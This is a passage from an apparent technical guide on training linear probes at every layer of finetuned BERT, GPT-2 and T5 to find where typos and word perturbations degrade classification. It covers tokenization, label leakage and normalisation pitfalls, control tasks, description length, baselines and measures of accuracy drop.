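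Deleting the last word of a text changes which token is probed in GPT-2 but not in BERT, whose classification token stays in place whichever word is deleted. Comparing the two models on this perturbation is therefore somewhat unfair to GPT-2. One control is to delete a similar word from the middle of the same text, which leaves the last token unchanged. Another is to end every text with the same token, such as a full stop, and perturb only what comes before it, but this works only if the model saw the same ending during finetuning. If some texts already end in a full stop, the deletion rule must also specify whether "last word" means the full stop or the word before it.

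Dropping the first word also changes how GPT-2 tokenizes the next one. The tokenizer treats the space before a word as part of the token, so "Hello" has one ID at the start of a text (15496) and another after a space (18435). When "A" is dropped from the example, "civilian" becomes the first word and loses its space, so the model gets a different token or tokens for it, which is an unintended change. Swapping words has the same effect whenever the first word moves. The tokenizer has an option that adds a space at the start of every text, but Hugging Face cautions that it may lower performance because GPT-2's pretraining didn't use it.

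### T5: two stacks to probe

T5's encoder has no single position from which the model takes its label. The decoder can attend to every encoder position, so the average hidden state over the non-padding tokens is a reasonable summary. However, the average weights all tokens equally, while attention weights some more than others, so the decoder might recover a label that a probe on the average would miss.

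In the decoder, the probe normally uses the hidden state at the first position, which holds a fixed start token (T5 uses its padding token). As with BERT's classification token, this hidden state is the same for every text at layer 0, so perturbing the text cannot lower a probe's accuracy there.

The next decoder layer is very different. The T5 code published by Hugging Face passes the encoder's finished output to every decoder block. If $E$ stands for this output and $g_k$ for the hidden state at the first decoder position after decoder block $k$, then

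$$g_k = F_k(g_{k-1}, E)$$

where $F_k$ is the computation in that block. Since $g_0$ is constant, everything that the first decoder position contains about the text comes from $E$. By decoder layer 1, it can already draw on the work of all twelve encoder blocks.

A probe's accuracy may therefore jump from chance to high in a single decoder block, and the harm from a typo may appear just as suddenly. Decoder layer 1 is the output of the thirteenth block the information passes through, so the fault may lie in any of the twelve encoder blocks before it. Anyone who probed only the decoder could miss this and conclude that T5's early layers are the most affected.

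For this reason both stacks need probes, for a total of 26 readings. If the drop grows from 2 points at encoder layer 1 to 12 points at encoder layer 12, and stays at about 12 points throughout the decoder, the simplest explanation is that the harm develops in the encoder and the decoder passes it on. If the drop is 2 points at every encoder layer and 12 in the decoder, the decoder may be failing to use information that is still there. A small difference between the last encoder layer and the first decoder layer means little, because one probe uses an average and the other a single position.

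#### Keeping the correct label out of the decoder

When T5 generates text, its decoder takes its own earlier outputs as input. During training, it takes the correct answer's tokens instead. If a user passes labels but no decoder input, Hugging Face's code builds the decoder input by shifting the labels one place to the right and putting the start token in front.

The first position is still safe to probe because the decoder's attention can't look ahead, but the input at the second position is the first token of the correct label. A probe there will score close to 100% at every layer on both clean and perturbed text, so the model will look perfectly robust. Averaging over the decoder's positions also leaks the label. High accuracy at decoder layer 0 reveals this error, because no information about the text can have reached that layer.

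Letting T5 generate its own answer avoids the leak, but the input at the second position is then the label the model has just chosen. A probe can copy that label, so every layer will show roughly the same drop as the model's final answers, and this flat profile doesn't show where the harm arose.

The safest method is to give the decoder only the start token. This leaves only one position to read and keeps the correct label out of the model. The label words must differ in their first token, or the output at that position won't distinguish them. T5's start token is also its padding token, so code that hides all padding from the decoder's attention would hide the start token as well.

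Some people finetune T5 with a separate classification layer instead of training it to generate the label as text. The probe then reads the hidden state at the token position that layer uses.

### The normalised last entry

The library returns the hidden states as a list with thirteen entries. For BERT, these correspond to layers 0 to 12, but for GPT-2 and T5, the last entry is slightly different from the output of layer 12.

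GPT-2 and T5 apply a final normalisation after the twelfth block. Hugging Face's code for both models saves a hidden state before each block, then saves the thirteenth (entry 12) after this normalisation. Entry 12 is therefore a rescaled version of the running sum, unlike entries 0 to 11, and the list doesn't include the unnormalised output of block 12. In T5, this applies to both the encoder and the decoder.

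The code for both models dates from 2020, but zucchini-nlp (2025), a developer of the library, notes that its language models still return the normalised state as the last entry, whereas most of its vision models return the state before normalisation. Neerudu and colleagues took their models from version 4.2.2 of the library, so their last-layer results for GPT-2 and T5 are probably based on the normalised state.

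The normalisation divides each vector by a measure of its size, which can create a false jump between layers 11 and 12. Suppose a probe's score is $w \cdot h - 4$, and that $w \cdot h$ is 6 for a clean text, so the score is 2 and the label is positive. A perturbation that halves the length of $h$ without changing its direction lowers the score to $3 - 4 = -1$, and the label flips. After normalisation, the clean and perturbed vectors are nearly identical, so the drop in score disappears. The rescaling would have had the same effect after block 11, but because it is applied only after block 12, that block appears to have repaired the damage.

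The final normalisation also multiplies each of the 768 numbers by a learned weight. Logistic regression usually includes a penalty on large probe weights, which favours features with large values, so these multipliers can change the accuracy on clean text too. Standardising the features before fitting the probe cancels the multipliers but not the division by each vector's size. The normalisation affects comparisons of distance even more, because the unit of measurement changes between layers.

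Hugging Face warns that the last entry in the list of hidden states doesn't always equal the final hidden state that the library returns separately. The two match in GPT-2 and T5, but only because both have gone through the final normalisation. The earlier entries haven't, so a match doesn't show that the last entry is comparable with them.

A hook, a small function that runs whenever a chosen part of the model finishes, can save the output of block 12 directly, before the final normalisation. Hugging Face's *Tracing model intermediate outputs* describes how current versions of the library collect hidden states with hooks. The unnormalised output can then serve as layer 12 when comparing layers. The normalised version is still worth keeping as a separate reading, since GPT-2's classifier and T5's output layer both use it, and T5's decoder receives the encoder's states in this form.

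A researcher could instead apply the final normalisation to every layer. This would treat all the layers the same way, but with multipliers that training fitted only to the last layer. The hook seems better for locating harm because it leaves the hidden states as the model computed them.

### Checking the choice against the model's own answer

You can check the position, the padding and the normalisation together by passing the vector saved from the end of the model through the model's own output layer and comparing the resulting scores with those the model gave for the same text. The two sets of scores should agree, except for rounding, on both clean and perturbed texts.

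For BERT, the vector is the classification token's state at layer 12, and the output layer includes the tanh step. For GPT-2, it is the normalised state of the last real token. For T5, it is the normalised state at the first decoder position. T5's output layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score that is linear in this state. If $u_a$ and $u_b$ are the output weights for the first tokens of two label words, T5 prefers the first label when

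$$(u_a - u_b) \cdot \tilde{g}_{12} > 0$$

where $\tilde{g}_{12}$ is the normalised state. In choosing between two labels, T5 thus acts as a linear classifier at its read position, even though it was built to generate text.

If the scores disagree, the cause is probably one of the errors in the table.

| Model | Position to probe | Reason | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Classification token from layer 1, with an average for layer 0 | The model takes its label from this token | Treating the zero drop at layer 0 as robustness, or forgetting the tanh step |
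| GPT-2 | Last token that is not padding | No other position can draw on the whole text | Reading a padding token, or an earlier token when padding is on the left |
| T5 encoder | Average over the real tokens | The decoder can draw on all of them | Including padding in the average, or not probing the encoder at all |
| T5 decoder | First position, with only the start token as input | T5 chooses its label word here | Supplying the correct label and reading a later position |
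| GPT-2 and T5, last layer | Same position, before the final normalisation | Earlier layers have not gone through this step | Comparing the library's last entry directly with layer 11 |

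## Training and checking a probe on every layer

A linear probe is easy to train, but the way it is trained can easily create false differences between layers. The penalty on its weights, the choice of training texts and the scores chosen for comparison can all affect which layer shows the largest accuracy drop.

### The probe and its loss

Suppose a task has two labels, written as $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. The probe for one layer gives each text the score $w \cdot x + b$, where $x$ is the text's standardised hidden state, and predicts the label from the sign of the score. Training finds the $w$ and $b$ that minimise

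$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\left(1+e^{-y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)}\right)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

over $n$ training texts. The first part is the log loss. A positive review with a score of 2 contributes 0.13 to the sum, and one with a score of −1 contributes 1.31. The second part is an L2 penalty, which makes large weights costly, and $\lambda$ sets its strength.

Without the penalty, the probe's weights can grow without limit, as *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains. A flat boundary can often separate the hidden states of the two classes almost perfectly. If it separates them completely, doubling $w$ and $b$ lowers the loss without changing any predicted class, so the fit never converges. Any positive $\lambda$ gives a finite solution.

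Perfect separation of the training texts is weak evidence about the model. A linear classifier on 768 numbers can fit any labelling of up to 769 texts, even a random one, unless their hidden states line up in some special way. A probe trained on 500 texts can therefore usually classify all of them correctly at almost any layer, so only its score on other texts is informative. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) shows how large the gap between training and test scores can be for more flexible probes, which were small neural networks with 1,024 hidden units. On their training examples, 591 of these probes had the right answer among their top ten predictions at least 95% of the time. On test examples, 426 of the 591 did so less than 10% of the time.

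The penalty also matters for the accuracy drop, because different weight vectors can classify the clean texts equally well but respond differently to the same typo. Gao and colleagues tested how stable the weights were by repeatedly removing a random fifth of the data and refitting. When they chose $\lambda$ separately for each layer, the median similarity between the refitted directions was 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.81 when they fixed $\lambda$ at $1/n$, the scikit-learn default ($C = 1$). Choosing $\lambda$ this way also raised accuracy by an average of 3.5 points across six language models and six datasets.

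### The procedure

```
freeze the finetuned model
save the hidden states of four sets of texts:
    FIT, TUNE and TEST (all clean), and TEST-PERTURBED
for each layer:
    compute the mean and standard deviation of each number over FIT
    standardise all four sets with those values
    for each penalty on a fixed list:
        train a probe on FIT and score it on TUNE
    keep the probe with the best score
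    score that probe on TEST and on TEST-PERTURBED
```

Standardising subtracts the mean from each of the 768 numbers and divides by the standard deviation. The perturbed texts must go through the same transformation as the clean ones. Subtracting their own mean instead would remove any shift that typos cause in all texts alike, which would hide some of the damage. A number that never varies has a standard deviation of zero, as in BERT's classification token at layer 0. Gao and colleagues replace that zero with 1.

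The penalty should be chosen on clean text only, because tuning it on perturbed text would select the probes that show the least damage. Every layer should get the same texts, list of penalties and stopping rule, but the best penalty may differ from layer to layer. If labelled text is scarce, the chosen probe can be refitted on FIT and TUNE together, as Gao and colleagues do.

### Keeping the finetuning texts out

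Hidden states of texts in the finetuning set may be easier to separate than those of new texts, because finetuning has already adjusted the model's weights to give these texts the right labels. This is a drawback of using the finetuning set as a convenient source of labelled text for the probes.

Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, studied an extreme form of this in image classifiers. When training continues long after a network fits its training set, the last-layer states of all training examples with the same label tend to shrink towards a single point. In a ResNet18 that sorts small photographs into ten categories, this happened for the training images but not for the test images. Their measure is simple enough to compute at any layer:

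$$\frac{\text{average squared distance of a state from the mean of its class}}{\text{average squared distance of the class means from the overall mean}}$$

If this ratio is much smaller for the finetuning texts than for new ones, the two sets are not interchangeable.

Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, found a milder effect in language models. They measured the distances between the clusters of states for different labels in the training set and in the test set, then correlated the two lists of distances. In a four-layer BERT, finetuning lowered the correlation from 0.96 to 0.72 for part-of-speech tagging, and from 0.82 to 0.44 for a task about the functions of prepositions. The correlation also fell in the other two tasks they measured this way.

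The bias is probably largest in late layers. *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (Merchant, Rahimtoroghi et al., 2020) found that finetuning mainly changes BERT's top layers, although training BERT to parse sentences changed most of the model. The evidence from networks that memorise wrong labels is less clear. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work that places memorisation mainly in the later layers, but its own experiments suggest that the outputs of individual layers keep much of their ability to generalise.

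These studies show that the states differ, but they don't measure how many points this difference adds to a probe's accuracy. Suppose a layer-12 probe scores 99% on clean finetuning texts, 92% on clean new texts and 84% on new texts with typos. Accuracy drops 15 points from the first score to the last, but 7 of those points have nothing to do with typos. At layer 3, the same scores might be 71%, 70% and 66%, so only 1 of the 5 points is unrelated to typos. Comparing clean finetuning texts with new texts that contain typos therefore makes the late layers look more fragile than they are.

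Fitting the probes on finetuning texts but testing them on new ones is less harmful, because the clean score then reflects performance on texts the model has not seen. But if the training clusters are tight and far apart, many boundaries separate them equally well, and the new texts may lie in the gap between them. A researcher can measure the effect by training two probes per layer, one on finetuning texts and one on an equal number of new texts, and scoring both on the same test set.

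The safest approach is to set some labelled text aside before finetuning. SST-2 can spare several thousand examples, but RTE is much smaller, so cross-validation on its development set may be more practical. The set is divided into, say, five parts, and each part is used in turn to test probes trained on the other four. Cross-validation also works for a downloaded model already finetuned on the whole training set. All versions of a text belong in the same part, and standardisation and tuning must use only the training parts.

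### How powerful should the probe be?

A probe with hidden layers can find patterns that a linear probe misses, but it can also learn more of the task itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked how much of a probe's success comes from the hidden states and how much from its capacity to memorise. They studied part-of-speech tagging with ELMo, an older language model with two main layers above its word representations. A powerful probe could identify each word and look up its usual tag.

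Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue for the opposite policy: always use the probe that performs best. They define the aim of probing as estimating the mutual information between the label $T$ and the hidden state $R$,

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

where $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the state is known. A probe's average log loss on new data, apart from sampling error, is never lower than $H(T \mid R)$. Every probe therefore gives a lower bound on the information, and the best probe gives the tightest one. On this view there is no difference between a probe learning the task and the states encoding it.

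The argument is sound, but it implies that this kind of information is useless for comparing layers. Pimentel and colleagues point out that BERT almost certainly gives different sentences different states, so a perfect probe could recover the sentence and everything it says about the label. Likewise, if the states at two layers both identify the perturbed text, a perfect probe would lose the same amount of accuracy to typos at both. That loss would measure how many sentences the typos had made ambiguous, but it wouldn't show which layers they affect.

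Pimentel and colleagues suggest that future work should define "ease of extraction" instead. A fixed linear probe is a crude version of this.

A sensible compromise is to report the linear probe's results and repeat the analysis with a small neural network. If the drop at a layer disappears with the network, the label was still readable there in a form the linear probe missed. The type of probe may also affect differences between scores less than the scores themselves. Spiridonov and colleagues reconstructed the inputs of layers in image networks from their outputs and compared pretrained layers with random ones. More powerful decoders recovered more, but the sign of the difference between pretrained and random layers stayed the same in 18 of 20 cases. This is encouraging, but the study did not cover text or typos, and the size of a difference may still change with the probe.

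### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang's control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag, so "cat" might be tagged as a past-tense verb wherever it appears. No linguistic rule can predict these tags, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
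|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The more powerful probe gains only a tenth of a point on the real task but is far better at memorising. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. A linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which could account for its higher accuracy.

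Pimentel and colleagues object that the best strategy for a control task is pure memorisation, so maximising selectivity favours probes that memorise badly, even though memory is part of knowing a language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the study, but other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that hidden states cannot contain the information needed for a random task. A state that identifies the word does contain that information, so the control score depends on the state as well as the probe.

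Control tasks need some redesign for whole texts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey that still recommends them, describes them only as random labels for inputs. Random labels work for words because the same words recur in the test set. Most reviews appear only once, so a probe that has memorised a random label for every training review will do no better than chance on new ones, and selectivity will equal accuracy on the real task minus chance.

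The random labels should instead depend on something that recurs, such as position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching a state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control therefore assigns a random label to each position. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat the second control, which shows that they use information other than position.

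A typo study could assign control labels based on the first word of each review, for example labeling all reviews that start with "the" positive and all those that start with "this" negative. A probe can predict these labels only by reading a surface detail, so the drop in its accuracy shows how much typos obscure that detail at each layer.

Selectivity is a poor measure of damage. If typos lower accuracy from 90% to 80% on the real task and from 70% to 50% on the control task, selectivity rises from 20 to 30 percentage points, although the real label has become harder to read. Reporting the two drops separately is better. If both drops follow the same pattern across layers, the probe for the real label may depend heavily on recognising individual words.

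### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures how much effort it takes to reach a given accuracy. In its setup, one person knows the labels and has to send them to another who has only the hidden states. The easier the labels are to predict from the states, the fewer bits the message needs.

In the version that is easier to implement, the sender divides the labels into blocks. The first block has no probe to help, so each of its labels costs $\log_2 K$ bits, where $K$ is the number of possible labels. Both people then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use its probabilities to encode the next block. The total is

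$$L = |B_1|\log_2 K - \sum_{i=2}^{S}\sum_{j\in B_i}\log_2 p_{i-1}(y_j \mid x_j)$$

where $B_i$ is block $i$, $S$ is the number of blocks and $p_{i-1}$ is the probe trained on all the blocks before block $i$.

For example, eight reviews with two possible labels can be split into blocks of two, two and four. Encoding the labels in the first block takes 2 bits. If the first probe gives each correct label in the second block a probability of 0.7, that block takes 1.03 bits. If the next probe gives each correct label in the third block a probability of 0.9, that block takes 0.61 bits. The total is 3.64 bits, compared with 8 bits without a probe. At another layer, the first probe might learn nothing and give each label 0.5, while the second still reaches 0.9. The total for that layer is 4.61 bits. The final probes are equally good at both layers, but the label is easier to learn from the first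 layer.

In Voita and Titov's experiments, a powerful probe on ELMo's word representations was more accurate on random tags than on real ones (96.3% against 93.7%), but the description length was 302,000 bits for the random tags and 173,000 for the real ones. Accuracy also ranked ELMo's two main layers differently depending on the random seed, while description length clearly separated them. Those probes had two hidden layers. A linear probe isn't comparably sensitive to its initialization, though an accuracy gap of 0.1 percentage points could still come from the choice of texts.

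Description length doesn't transfer directly to the accuracy drop, because it requires training new probes as the data arrive. Computing it on perturbed text means using retrained probes, which answer a different question from clean-trained ones. For a clean-trained probe, the closest equivalent is the average number of extra bits that the perturbation costs,

$$\log_2 p(y \mid x) - \log_2 p(y \mid x')$$

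where $x$ and $x'$ are the clean and perturbed states of one text. If typos lower the probability of the correct label from 0.9 to 0.6, the cost is 0.58 bits, but accuracy does not change. This measure can therefore detect damage earlier. It is also sensitive to a few overconfident mistakes, since a correct label with a probability of 0.001 costs about 10 bits. A study that reports it should choose the penalty by log loss on clean text instead of by accuracy.

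### Baselines

| Baseline | How to compute it | Why it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Majority class | Always predict the most common label | A layer near this score has little room to drop |
| Shuffled labels | Shuffle the labels in FIT and retrain the probes | Test scores clearly above chance suggest that texts have leaked between sets |
| Pretrained model | Repeat the analysis on the model before finetuning | Shows whether finetuning created the drop |
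| Random weights | Repeat it on an untrained model of the same design | Shows what the tokens and the architecture can produce without any training |

Probes can score well even on layers with random weights. Alain and Bengio found that in an untrained network for recognising digits, probe error fell from 8% at the input to 2% after some of the random layers. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained word representations but replaced the weights above them with random ones. A first-layer probe's accuracy on part-of-speech tagging fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%.

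Comparing results at each layer can reveal differences that the average doesn't show. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) looked for signs of memorised text in small language models. In a 70-million-parameter model, its measure averaged 0.323 across the layers, compared with 0.188 for the same architecture with random weights, so more than half of the average effect appeared without training. But the effect peaked at the fourth layer in the trained model, while with random weights it was strongest in the first layer and absent by the last.

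Suppose that in a typo study, probes on token averages lose 6 points in an untrained BERT and 9 in the finetuned one. Because the untrained model also loses points, not all 9 points reflect what the finetuned model learned in pretraining or finetuning. The 3-point difference isn't a reliable measure of that learning either, because the untrained model starts from a lower clean score and has less room to fall. A report should therefore show the clean and perturbed scores of both models side by side.

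### When a probe detects the format of the task

A probe can beat every baseline and still read something other than the intended property. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, tested whether the language model Qwen3-14B has separate internal representations for three types of reasoning. They used 250 questions of each type:

- Deductive questions came from LogiQA 2.0, a set of logic problems with four possible answers.
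- Inductive questions came from ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions that also has four possible answers.
- Abductive questions, which ask for the best explanation of two observations, came from αNLI and had two possible answers.

Linear probes on the last input token identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy at layer 32 of 40, far above chance in a permutation test. But each type of reasoning came from a different dataset, so a probe could get the same score by recognising the dataset, and probes trained to identify the dataset also reached 100%. The probes still separated LogiQA from ARC almost perfectly when only four-answer questions were used, so the number of answers can't be the only clue. Differences in vocabulary or style may be enough.

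Sahoo and colleagues then used linear regression to remove everything in the hidden states that they could predict from the dataset, the number of answers and the response length. Probe accuracy fell to about 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%. They conclude that the separation came entirely from format.

This conclusion goes too far because the dataset completely determines the label in this design, so removing the dataset also removes the label. After the regression, all three classes have almost the same mean. When classes have equal sizes and equal means, the loss of a logistic regression is lowest at $w = 0$, so the probe's accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the model did represent types of reasoning. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that this step may remove genuine signal and leave a version without the dataset variable to future work.

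Another of their controls, a classifier that received only the number of answers, scored 33.3%. It should have been able to score about 67%, because the number of answers is enough to identify αNLI with certainty, so the fit may have failed.

They also looked for differences in how the model reasoned by comparing its written answers with short descriptions of the three types. The closest description matched the intended type 42.5% of the time. That is not much above chance, but with 750 questions the sampling error is only about 2 points, so the excess is probably real. Finally, they tried to steer the model by shifting its hidden states from one type towards another. This corrected 40.0% of its wrong answers, compared with 31.7% for random shifts, and 5 of the 20 random directions did at least as well. The test used at most 15 questions, which is too few to rule out a moderate effect.

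The study establishes that the 100% score could reflect either reasoning or format. Even when a probe reads the right property, the model may not use it. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) could read bracket nesting depth with 82% accuracy from a model that got every answer wrong on the bracket task.

Typo studies avoid the worst of this problem if every text appears in both a clean and a perturbed version with the same label. A probe may still rely on text length, which typos also change. There are three ways to check for this:

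- Train a classifier on the number of tokens alone. If it does no better than the majority class, length is unlikely to explain much.
- Shuffle the labels among texts of similar length and retrain the probes. Any accuracy above the majority class then comes from length.
- Use regression on the clean training texts to estimate how length affects the hidden states, subtract that effect from both clean and perturbed states, and retrain the probes. If the drop at a layer shrinks a lot, length probably explains part of it.

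The last check is safe only when length and label are weakly related, for the same reason that removing the dataset went wrong in the reasoning study. If the texts come from several sources, each should have the same mix of labels. Otherwise, a probe can learn that reviews from one website are usually positive, and its accuracy will drop whenever a perturbation makes the website harder to recognise.

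## Turning layer scores into an affected layer

Probing gives two accuracies for every layer, one on clean text and one on perturbed text. To identify an affected layer, a researcher has to turn each pair into a single number and pick the layer where that number is most extreme. Researchers can reasonably do this in several ways, and their choice can change which layer they pick from the same data.

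### Four measures

For a probe trained on clean text at a given layer, let $C$ be its accuracy on clean text and $P$ its accuracy on the perturbed versions of the same texts. Let $g$ be the accuracy of always guessing the most common label, which is 0.5 for two equally common labels.

| Measure | Formula | What it tells |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy drop | $C - P$ | How many more texts the probe gets wrong |
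| Robustness score | $P / C$ | What fraction of its accuracy the probe keeps |
| Share of above-chance accuracy lost | $(C - P)/(C - g)$ | How much of its advantage over guessing the probe loses |
| Increase in the drop | Drop at this layer minus drop at the previous measured layer | Where the drop grows |

The invented example below shows how they can disagree. The task has two equally common labels, and the test set has 1,000 pairs of clean and perturbed texts. The layer 0 probe scores at chance because its input vector is the same for every text, as with BERT's classification token.

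| Layer | Clean | Perturbed | Accuracy drop | Robustness score | Above-chance share lost | Increase in the drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | .50 | .50 | .00 | 1.000 | undefined | – |
| 3 | .68 | .62 | .06 | .912 | 33% | .06 |
| 6 | .80 | .66 | .14 | .825 | 47% | .08 |
| 9 | .90 | .74 | .16 | .822 | 40% | .02 |
| 12 | .92 | .77 | .15 | .837 | 36% | −.01 |

The accuracy drop and the robustness score identify layer 9 as the affected layer, while the other two measures identify layer 6. The two layers have nearly equal robustness scores. If the probe at layer 6 had classified 65% of the perturbed texts correctly instead of 66%, the robustness score would have identified layer 6, but the accuracy drop would still have identified layer 9.

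The share of above-chance accuracy lost accounts for how far a layer's accuracy can fall before it reaches chance. At layer 6, the probe beats guessing by 30 points and loses 14, or about 47% of its advantage. At layer 9, it beats guessing by 40 points and loses 16, or 40%. However, the share is unreliable for weak probes. A probe that falls from 52% to 50% has lost all of its advantage, but the drop might reflect only 20 texts out of 1,000. It is sensible to set a minimum in advance, such as 10 points above guessing, and to leave out layers whose probes start below it.

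The robustness score has the opposite problem. It includes the accuracy a model would get by guessing, so it can make a large loss look small. Neerudu and colleagues use it to describe whole models. Their finetuned BERT got 64.1% of RTE right and had a robustness score of 0.84 when they dropped the nouns, which means its accuracy fell to about 54% (0.84 × 64.1%). If guessing gets 50%, the model lost nearly three quarters of its above-chance accuracy.

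BERT's robustness score on WNLI was 1.00 for dropping, swapping and adding words. Its accuracy was 65.1%, and Wang and colleagues report that 65% of the test examples have the label "not entailment". A model that always gave this answer would have about the same accuracy, and perturbing the text could not lower it. *Human vs. Muppet* (2019) reports that no system on the GLUE leaderboard had yet beaten the constant answer on WNLI, so it would not have been unusual for BERT to behave this way.

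Robustness scores for CoLA aren't comparable with the others either. CoLA is scored by Matthews correlation, which is 0 for guessing, so its robustness score already measures the share of above-chance performance that remains. This makes CoLA look more fragile than tasks scored by accuracy, even without the effect of the changed labels discussed earlier.

When one label is more common than the other, a perturbed score can fall below $g$, because the perturbation may make the probe predict the rarer label more often. The share lost then exceeds 100%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two labels, avoids this problem because a probe that always predicts the same label scores 50%, whichever label that is.

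The increase in the drop comes closest to locating where harm arises, since a layer that only carries over the drop from the layer before it gets a value of zero. Its resolution depends on the spacing of the probes. In the example, the value for layer 6 covers blocks 4, 5 and 6. The increase also reflects growth in clean accuracy. If the share lost had stayed at 33% from layer 3 to layer 6, the drop would still have risen from 6 to 10 points, so only 4 of the 8 additional points come from the increase in the share lost.

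### Splitting the drop in two

A clean-trained probe can fail because the perturbed hidden states no longer separate the labels, or because they separate them along a different direction. A retrained probe, fitted on perturbed texts and tested on other perturbed texts, helps to tell these apart. If $R$ is its accuracy, then

$$C - P = (C - R) + (R - P)$$

The difference $C - R$ is the *readability loss*, the label information that a linear probe can no longer read even after retraining. The difference $R - P$ is the *mismatch*, the label information that the retrained linear probe can read but the clean-trained probe cannot.

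| Layer | Retrained probe | Readability loss | Mismatch | Total drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | .50 | .00 | .00 | .00 |
| 3 | .64 | .04 | .02 | .06 |
| 6 | .74 | .06 | .08 | .14 |
| 9 | .83 | .07 | .09 | .16 |
| 12 | .84 | .08 | .07 | .15 |

At layer 6, the readability loss is 6 points and the mismatch is 8, so more than half of the drop disappears when the probe can adapt. The readability loss grows until layer 12, while the mismatch peaks at layer 9.

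*How Robust is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?* (Shi, Torr and colleagues, 2022) applied the same split to image networks and showed that similar total drops in accuracy can have different causes. Each image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph. In training, a 0 always came with a car and a 1 with a plane, so the digit alone was enough to predict the label. In the test, the pairings were random and the classifier had to identify the photograph. Accuracy fell by about 48 points for a network trained on labels, and by about the same amount on average for three networks trained without labels. Retraining the linear classifier recovered less than 1 point for the first network but about 35 points for the other three. The photograph was almost absent from the first network's features, whereas the others still represented it.

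Mismatch can also be the main problem in finetuned networks. *Domain-Adjusted Regression* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2022) finetuned an image network on pictures from several sources and tested it on a new source. It then retrained only the last linear layer, using labelled pictures from both the old and new sources. This beat the best existing methods by roughly 10 to 15 points and usually performed nearly as well as retraining the whole network.

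Their classifier had to work on both the old and new sources, which suggests adding a third probe to typo studies, trained on a mixture of clean and perturbed texts. If this probe does about as well on each kind of text as the probe trained on that kind alone, a single direction works for both, and the clean-trained probe failed only because its training data contained no typos.

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* that testing a trained probe on unfamiliar text reveals nothing about how generally a language model can use its knowledge. They therefore avoided the mismatch by training and testing probes on the same kind of altered text, including statements with typos and unusual word order. True and false statements still became harder to separate as the text became less like ordinary writing, which is evidence of readability loss.

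Their argument goes too far for a finetuned classifier, because the model's output layer is fixed after finetuning and isn't retrained for perturbed text. A mismatch at layer 12 can therefore produce wrong labels, just as a readability loss can. The importance of a mismatch at earlier layers is less clear, because later blocks may be able to use the new direction even though the probe can't.

The split is fair only if both probes get the same number of training texts and the penalty is chosen separately for each. A retrained probe with too few texts will score badly for that reason alone, and the shortfall will look like readability loss. Sampling error can also make the mismatch slightly negative, as it did in some of Shi and colleagues' digit-recognition results.

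Mismatch can occur even when the direction hasn't changed. A typo may shift all the hidden states by a similar amount, so that the old direction still works but needs a new threshold. To check this, one can keep the clean-trained weights $w$ and refit only the constant $b$ on perturbed training texts. If that removes most of the mismatch, the perturbation mainly biases the probe towards one label.

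### What later layers can restore

The *data processing inequality* limits what later computation can do about lost information. If $Z$ depends on $X$ only through $Y$, then

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. Let $T$ be the correct label and $H_\ell$ the hidden states at all positions of layer $\ell$ together. In BERT or GPT-2, the next block computes $H_{\ell+1}$ from $H_\ell$ and nothing else, so

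$$I(T;H_{\ell+1}) \le I(T;H_\ell)$$

The reason is simple: anyone who has $H_\ell$ can run the next block themselves, so $H_{\ell+1}$ cannot tell them anything new.

Suppose a perturbation drops the last word from "the film is good" and "the film is bad". Both become "the film is", so their hidden states are identical in every layer, and no block can recover which review was positive.

The inequality applies to all positions together, so a single position can still gain information through attention, as BERT's classification token does. In T5's decoder, the inequality holds only for the decoder's states and the encoder's output together. A probe at the read position can therefore stop detecting the label at one layer and detect it again at a later one without violating the inequality.

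Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) found a related difference in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, where they tried to tell from a language model's hidden states whether it had seen a document during pretraining. They scored this by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen known document scores higher than a randomly chosen new one. Replacing the last token's hidden state at one layer changed the AUC by less than 0.01, while adding noise to every position in roughly the first eight layers lowered it by 0.26 to 0.41. Their explanation is that later layers can recover from a change at one position but not from noise at all of them.

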